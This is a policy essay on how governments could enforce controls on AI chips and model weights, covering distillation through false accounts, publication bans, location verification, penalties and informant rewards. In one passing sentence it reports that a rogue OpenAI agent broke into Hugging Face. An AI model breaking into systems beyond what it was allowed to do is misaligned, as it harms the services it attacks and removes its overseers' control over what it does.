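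Chinese officials replied at talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July, defending distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is common worldwide and isn't illegal in itself, but their reply doesn't address accounts opened under false names. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, so distilling their models through those accounts may breach a contract even where it is legal.

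Distillation is avoidance when it is a response to chip controls. The US control on model weights wouldn't have stopped it either, because BIS expressly placed no new restrictions on using a model through an online service.

A further weakness of checks on customers is that customers can share a model's answers. Once someone publishes a collection of them, other developers can train on it without opening an account. Another Reuters review, covering more than 80 papers and patents, found that Chinese military researchers have trained defence systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

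The VPN record is directly relevant to these false accounts. In both cases, users hide who or where they are from an online service, and a blocked user can cheaply return under another name. But a distiller needs thousands or millions of answers, while someone evading an age check needs to get past it only once. That volume gives a provider patterns to look for. Even so, closing 90% of such accounts would achieve little if the distiller had already collected most of the answers it wanted from each.

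### Secrecy before release

Keeping weights secret is the most promising of the three ways to control them, and the piracy and VPN records provide little evidence about how well it would work. A pirated film has usually been shown to thousands of people already, whereas a closed model can stay in a few data centres, and its developer has strong commercial reasons to protect it.

Industrial espionage and insider leaks are better precedents, but nobody has a reliable rate for either. The public cases suggest that a careful company can avoid casual leaks like Meta's and Mistral's by not sharing the weights. They don't show whether such a company could keep out a well-resourced state.

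Keeping a model's weights secret can be useful even if they are eventually stolen. If a thief gets them a year after the developer finished the model, other developers may have caught up by then, and governments will have had a year to prepare for what it can do. But distillation reduces this benefit, since rivals can start training their own models on its outputs on the day its developer offers it to customers.

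### Limits on publication

A ban on publishing weights would be easy to police within one country. Few developers can train a leading model, and they usually publish under their own names to win users and credit, which would expose a breach. The circumvention rate among domestic companies would probably be low.

An American ban wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and American users could download their models instead. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models, and that researchers say this is helping to close the gap with the United States. The government could order internet providers to block the download sites, and the piracy and VPN records do apply to such blocks. Blocks like Britain's would probably deter many casual users, but they would hardly slow down a company or criminal group that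 needed to download one file once.

A ban would also have drawbacks for security. The United States was reportedly considering one when a rogue OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in the summer of 2026. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes how an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu helped contain the breach.

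The US government has struggled to enforce this kind of rule before. In 1991, when exporting strong encryption required a licence, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program. Copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated for three years and ended the case in 1996 without charges. By then, people around the world were using PGP.

An agreement among the few countries with leading developers would avoid most of the displacement. It would need to include all of them, because model weights released in one country become available everywhere.

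### Recall after release

Piracy is the closest precedent for attempts to recall model weights, and the outlook is poor. After LLaMA leaked, Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted the files or tools for downloading them. The notices removed some links, but the model kept circulating. If 1,000 people had downloaded a model and a government managed to delete 99% of the copies, any one of the ten people who still had it could make it widely available again within a day.

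Takedowns can still make a model harder to find and discourage established companies from using it. Film studios benefit when pirated copies are harder to find, because each viewer who gives up on piracy may pay for a film. With a dangerous model, the people who give up are the ones who pose the least risk. Closing Megaupload worked unusually well because one company held so many of the files. A popular model's weights are on private drives in many countries within hours of release, and no court order can reach them all.

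## Choosing enforcement measures that lower the rate

Epoch AI's central estimate of a 25% detection rate applies to conditions that governments can change. For most of the period it covers, exporters could ship advanced chips to much of Southeast Asia without a licence, and hardly any chips had location verification. The known cases give some idea of which changes would have stopped them.

### Checks before a sale

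A licence requirement means the government checks a shipment before it leaves instead of afterwards. Several of the alleged American schemes sent chips through Malaysia, Thailand or Singapore at a time when a false customer name was enough to make the paperwork look valid. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS staff review an application for most orders to those countries. An obscure firm asking for hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers would at least have to explain what the servers were for.

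The rule is too new to have produced any evidence. The rush of Supermicro servers into China just before the 2025 caps were due suggests that smugglers take such limits seriously. But licences delay honest buyers and take up staff time, and smugglers can reroute through countries that aren't among the five on the list, such as Japan, which some of the Taiwanese servers allegedly passed through.

Sellers can also check their customers. Grunewald and Fist want chip companies to strengthen these checks, demand the same of their distributors and tell BIS what they have done. Including distributors matters because established resellers can be the weak point, as Lui's business allegedly was. For companies that rent out chips, Ansari describes a fuller check of the customer's ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose. A customer refused by one provider can still go to another, or split its order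 among several, unless providers share what they know.

Customer checks have a mixed record. Nvidia turned away the group that allegedly tried to ship chips through Thailand, but Flying Tiger and Supermicro's large Southeast Asian buyer both got through the checks. Prosecutors say insiders helped in both cases. Requiring more forms wouldn't have solved that problem, but having someone with no stake in the sale make the final decision might have.

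### Inspections and a registry

People can move a serial-number label from a real server to a dummy, so inspectors should switch the machine on and read the chips' identities from the hardware. They should also choose which machines to check and give as little notice as possible.

Random inspections can catch large diversions with only a few checks, but they need many more to catch small ones. Suppose Nvidia's first count of Megaspeed's chips was right, and 50,000 of 136,000 were missing. If an inspector had picked ten servers at random from the sales records, the chance of finding all ten would have been about 1%. If only 1% of the servers were missing, the inspector would have needed to check about 300 for a 95% chance of noticing. Random inspections also need the host country's cooperation.

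Inspectors can sample chips at random only if they have a complete list of them. Grunewald and Fist think BIS could use its existing powers to require a notice whenever someone exports or re-exports a controlled chip or transfers its ownership. Those notices would form a registry of chips and their owners. Most existing chips would be easy to add to the registry, since Epoch AI can already trace more than three-quarters of them to a company.

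A chip registry would have helped against schemes that relied on resale, because the last registered owner would have to account for a missing chip. It would need to include sales within the United States. The straw purchasers in Operation Gatekeeper allegedly claimed to be buying for American customers, among others, and a list of exports alone would have missed those orders. A smuggler could file a false notice, but an inspector would then have a specific claim to check.

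### Making a chip prove where it is

To verify a chip's location, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

**Greatest possible distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2**

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply five milliseconds later, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. It could be in Johor, just across the border, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance.

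The VPNs that defeat age checks don't work against this test, because the detour delays the reply and makes the chip seem further away. A dummy server would also fail, because it has no key to sign with.

The method has three main weaknesses. Someone who extracted a chip's key could put the key in another machine in Johor and use the chip in China. A smuggler could keep the chip offline, so a failure to respond has to have consequences, such as an inspection or a halt to further sales. An honest owner with a slow connection may also fail the test. Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't need to be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is also the standard in nuclear inspections. But someone then has to visit the hardware to look for that evidence.

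Accuracy depends on how close the servers are and how directly the signals travel. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish between neighbouring warehouses in Johor.

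### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence. It estimates a chip's location from signal delays and from data that servers report about themselves (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. The records are used in BIS audits (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, 2026).

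Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips. Nvidia has given no date for the new requirement. It would apply to a company like Megaspeed, but not to an American reseller like EarthMade or to a foreign company that said it was buying servers for its own use, as Supermicro's customer did.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further by making the Commerce Department require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips. The choice matters because attestations are signed statements, which smugglers have allegedly been faking.

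The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the full package within days. One of the other two bills would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell line, which includes the B200 and B300. The other would restrict chipmaking equipment.

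Scott gave that approval shortly before questioning Jensen Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive after a brief absence. Huang told the committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman (2026), *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. Two days earlier, House members had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours, and the top Republican there said that Huang had "recanted" his position on smuggling (Curi (2026), *Willful blindness*). The Senate committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

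Nvidia had previously said there was no evidence of chip diversion, so Huang's admission removes one argument against tracking. It doesn't establish how many chips went missing or what Nvidia knew. Scott demanded that the company preserve all related records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), which could eventually improve the smuggling estimates.

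### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's own staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia now says that Fleet Intelligence can verify a chip's identity and location, so the claim of infeasibility is hard to sustain. The tool remains untested against owners who want to deceive it.

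A log of chip locations could show Nvidia or the US government how much computing power a company has and where, so privacy is a fair concern. A regulator mainly needs to know whether a chip is in a forbidden country, so a verification service could report only that and delete the rest of the data. Fleet Intelligence also lets customers monitor their chips' performance, so its records could reveal more than a location test would.

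The security objection depends on what the feature can do. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and the company replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and shouldn't have them. A location test alone doesn't let anyone control a chip from outside, though any new software can have flaws. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and someone would have to verify that licence before the chip could connect. That would be much more effective against smuggling, since a stolen chip could become useless. But a hacker or a hostile official who gained control of the licences might be able to shut down lawful data centres.

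Critics also warn about lost sales. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress should leave the chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the industry. Nvidia does have sales to lose in China, where it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in its latest quarter. But tracking and the proposed sales ban have separate costs. Tracking does not ban any lawful sales, although some foreign customers may look for other suppliers because of it.

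They might buy Chinese chips, and Beijing has its own reasons to encourage that. It has denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). For now, Huawei makes too few chips to replace many of Nvidia's. Grunewald and Fist also found that of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 with publicly known hardware, only two were trained on Chinese chips. This objection will become stronger if Chinese production grows, so introducing a tracking requirement now has less of a downside than it may in a few years.

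### When smuggling stops paying

Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $100 million and sells them in China for $150 million. The authorities detect one such deal in four, but only after the sale, so the smuggler keeps the $50 million gain either way. For the trade to lose money on average, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of having to pay it.

**$50 million ÷ 0.25 = $200 million**

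The next table repeats the calculation for other detection rates. The last column is closer to the reported market for B300 servers, which sell in China for nearly double the American price.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the servers sell for $150 million | Penalty needed if they sell for $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 million | $1 billion |
| 25% | $200 million | $400 million |
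| 50% | $100 million | $200 million |

Early detection matters more than a large fine. If officers seized the servers before the sale in one deal out of four, the smuggler would gain $50 million on each of the other three deals and lose the $100 million purchase price on the fourth. A fine of just over $50 million would then make the trade unprofitable, about a quarter of the fine needed if officers caught the same share of deals only after the sale.

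For large deals, US law caps the civil fine at twice the value of the transaction. In the first example, the cap is $200 million if the transaction is valued at the purchase price, so the maximum fine would only make the smuggler break even. Prosecutors can add criminal penalties. Penalties in recent cases against established companies have varied widely.

| Company and year | Sales at issue | Penalty | Penalty ÷ sales |
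|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | $1.1 billion of hard drives to Huawei | $300 million | 0.27 |
| Cadence, 2025 | About $45 million of chip design tools to a Chinese military university | About $140 million | About 3 |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | About $126 million of chipmaking equipment to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker | About $252 million | 2 |

The last two penalties would meet the standard in the first example. Seagate's fine was far smaller relative to the sales involved, but ordinary sales earn a much lower margin than smuggling. BIS said the fine was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's profit from those sales. If one in four violations is detected, a fine must be more than four times the profit to deter them.

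All three companies had offices, investors and other business to protect. A shell company can't pay $200 million, and its owners can abandon it. Raising the maximum fine would therefore do little to deter the typical smuggler, but it would give chip makers and large resellers a reason to be more careful.

Prison changes the calculation because people can't leave a prison sentence behind in a shell company. US law allows up to 20 years for wilful export violations. This probably deters helpers more than organisers. An employee who receives $500,000 for approving a false customer, and faces a one-in-four chance of prison, loses on average if the sentence is worse than losing $2 million. Most people would probably consider several years in prison worse than that. The organiser in the first example gains 100 times as much for the same risk.

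Organisers can also escape to places where the police won't arrest them. One of the three Supermicro defendants and the head of Flying Tiger are still at large. If the authorities could punish only half the organisers they identified, the chance of punishment would fall from 25% to 12.5%, and the penalty would have to feel as bad as losing $400 million. If a foreign state protected all of them, no penalty would deter them. That state could also compensate smugglers for their losses, or pay more than any commercial buyer would. The authorities would then have to concentrate on people and companies they can reach, such as resellers, freight firms and the sellers' own staff.

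The real chance of punishment is probably below 25%, because Epoch AI's rate includes cases that only journalists discovered. If tougher enforcement makes chips scarcer in China, the price will rise and attract some smugglers back. But buyers can afford fewer chips at higher prices, so the controls would still have some effect.

### Informants and investigators

Rewards for informants raise the detection rate by encouraging people who already know about a scheme to report it. Server smuggling requires buyers, warehouse workers, drivers and bookkeepers. If ten people know about a scheme and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

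The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects with their help. It had paid more than $2.2 billion by late 2024, and Grunewald and Fist calculate that these payments correspond to at least $7 billion in penalties. They want Congress to create a similar programme for export controls, as senators from both parties proposed in a bill in April 2025. An informant who received 10% of a $200 million penalty would get $20 million, probably more than most people who help smugglers could earn from the smuggling.

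That example depends on collecting the penalty, which is difficult when the offender is a shell company. The programme would need its own funding, perhaps from seized chips, to pay for good information about smugglers who have no assets to seize. Rewards will also be less effective inside China, where selling the chips is legal and informing the US government is dangerous.

Tips, licence applications and location records are useful only if someone has time to read them. In mid-2025, BIS had a budget of $191 million, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million for the following year. The $122 million increase is about the price of one order for 2,400 H100s that journalists uncovered in 2024. Grunewald and Fist calculated that smugglers' profits from just three reported cases were probably more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget.

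One argument for giving BIS more funding is that it would probably pay for itself in fines. That is plausible for cases like Applied Materials, but less so for smuggling through shell companies. A better reason is that BIS needs people in the countries where chips go missing. In 2023, a single BIS officer was responsible for export checks across Southeast Asia and Australasia.

### What to do first

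A regulator with limited resources should begin with unannounced random inspections of the largest recent buyers in the countries where chips have gone missing. Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. If the allegations are right, checking ten randomly chosen servers would probably have exposed either case. BIS could identify these buyers from the sales records of Nvidia and the server makers, without waiting for a full registry.

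BIS should next make proof of location a condition of new export licences. Grunewald and Fist proposed this in 2025, when shipments to the main transit countries didn't need licences. Most shipments to five of those countries now do, so BIS could cover much of the known smuggling route without waiting for the Chip Security Act. The proof should go directly to BIS as well as to Nvidia, because Nvidia has a stake in the result. Inspectors could then spend their time on chips that stop responding to location checks.

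Rewards for informants should come third. Most known discoveries depended on someone who handled the goods, and a reward programme costs little until it produces results, but Congress has to approve it first. A registry can follow gradually as notices of exports and sales accumulate. Larger fines are a lower priority because those most likely to smuggle are the least likely to pay them.

Chips that count their own operations or enforce limits belong last among these measures. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. They might eventually matter for a treaty, so it makes sense to fund the research early, but they can't help with the chips that smugglers are moving now.

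This order suits a rule with a high threshold, where the danger comes from a few large clusters. But a regulator enforcing the treaty draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP would have to worry about a buyer with roughly 320 H100s, or 40 servers. Random visits would miss many diversions of that size, so location checks on every new chip would have to come first.
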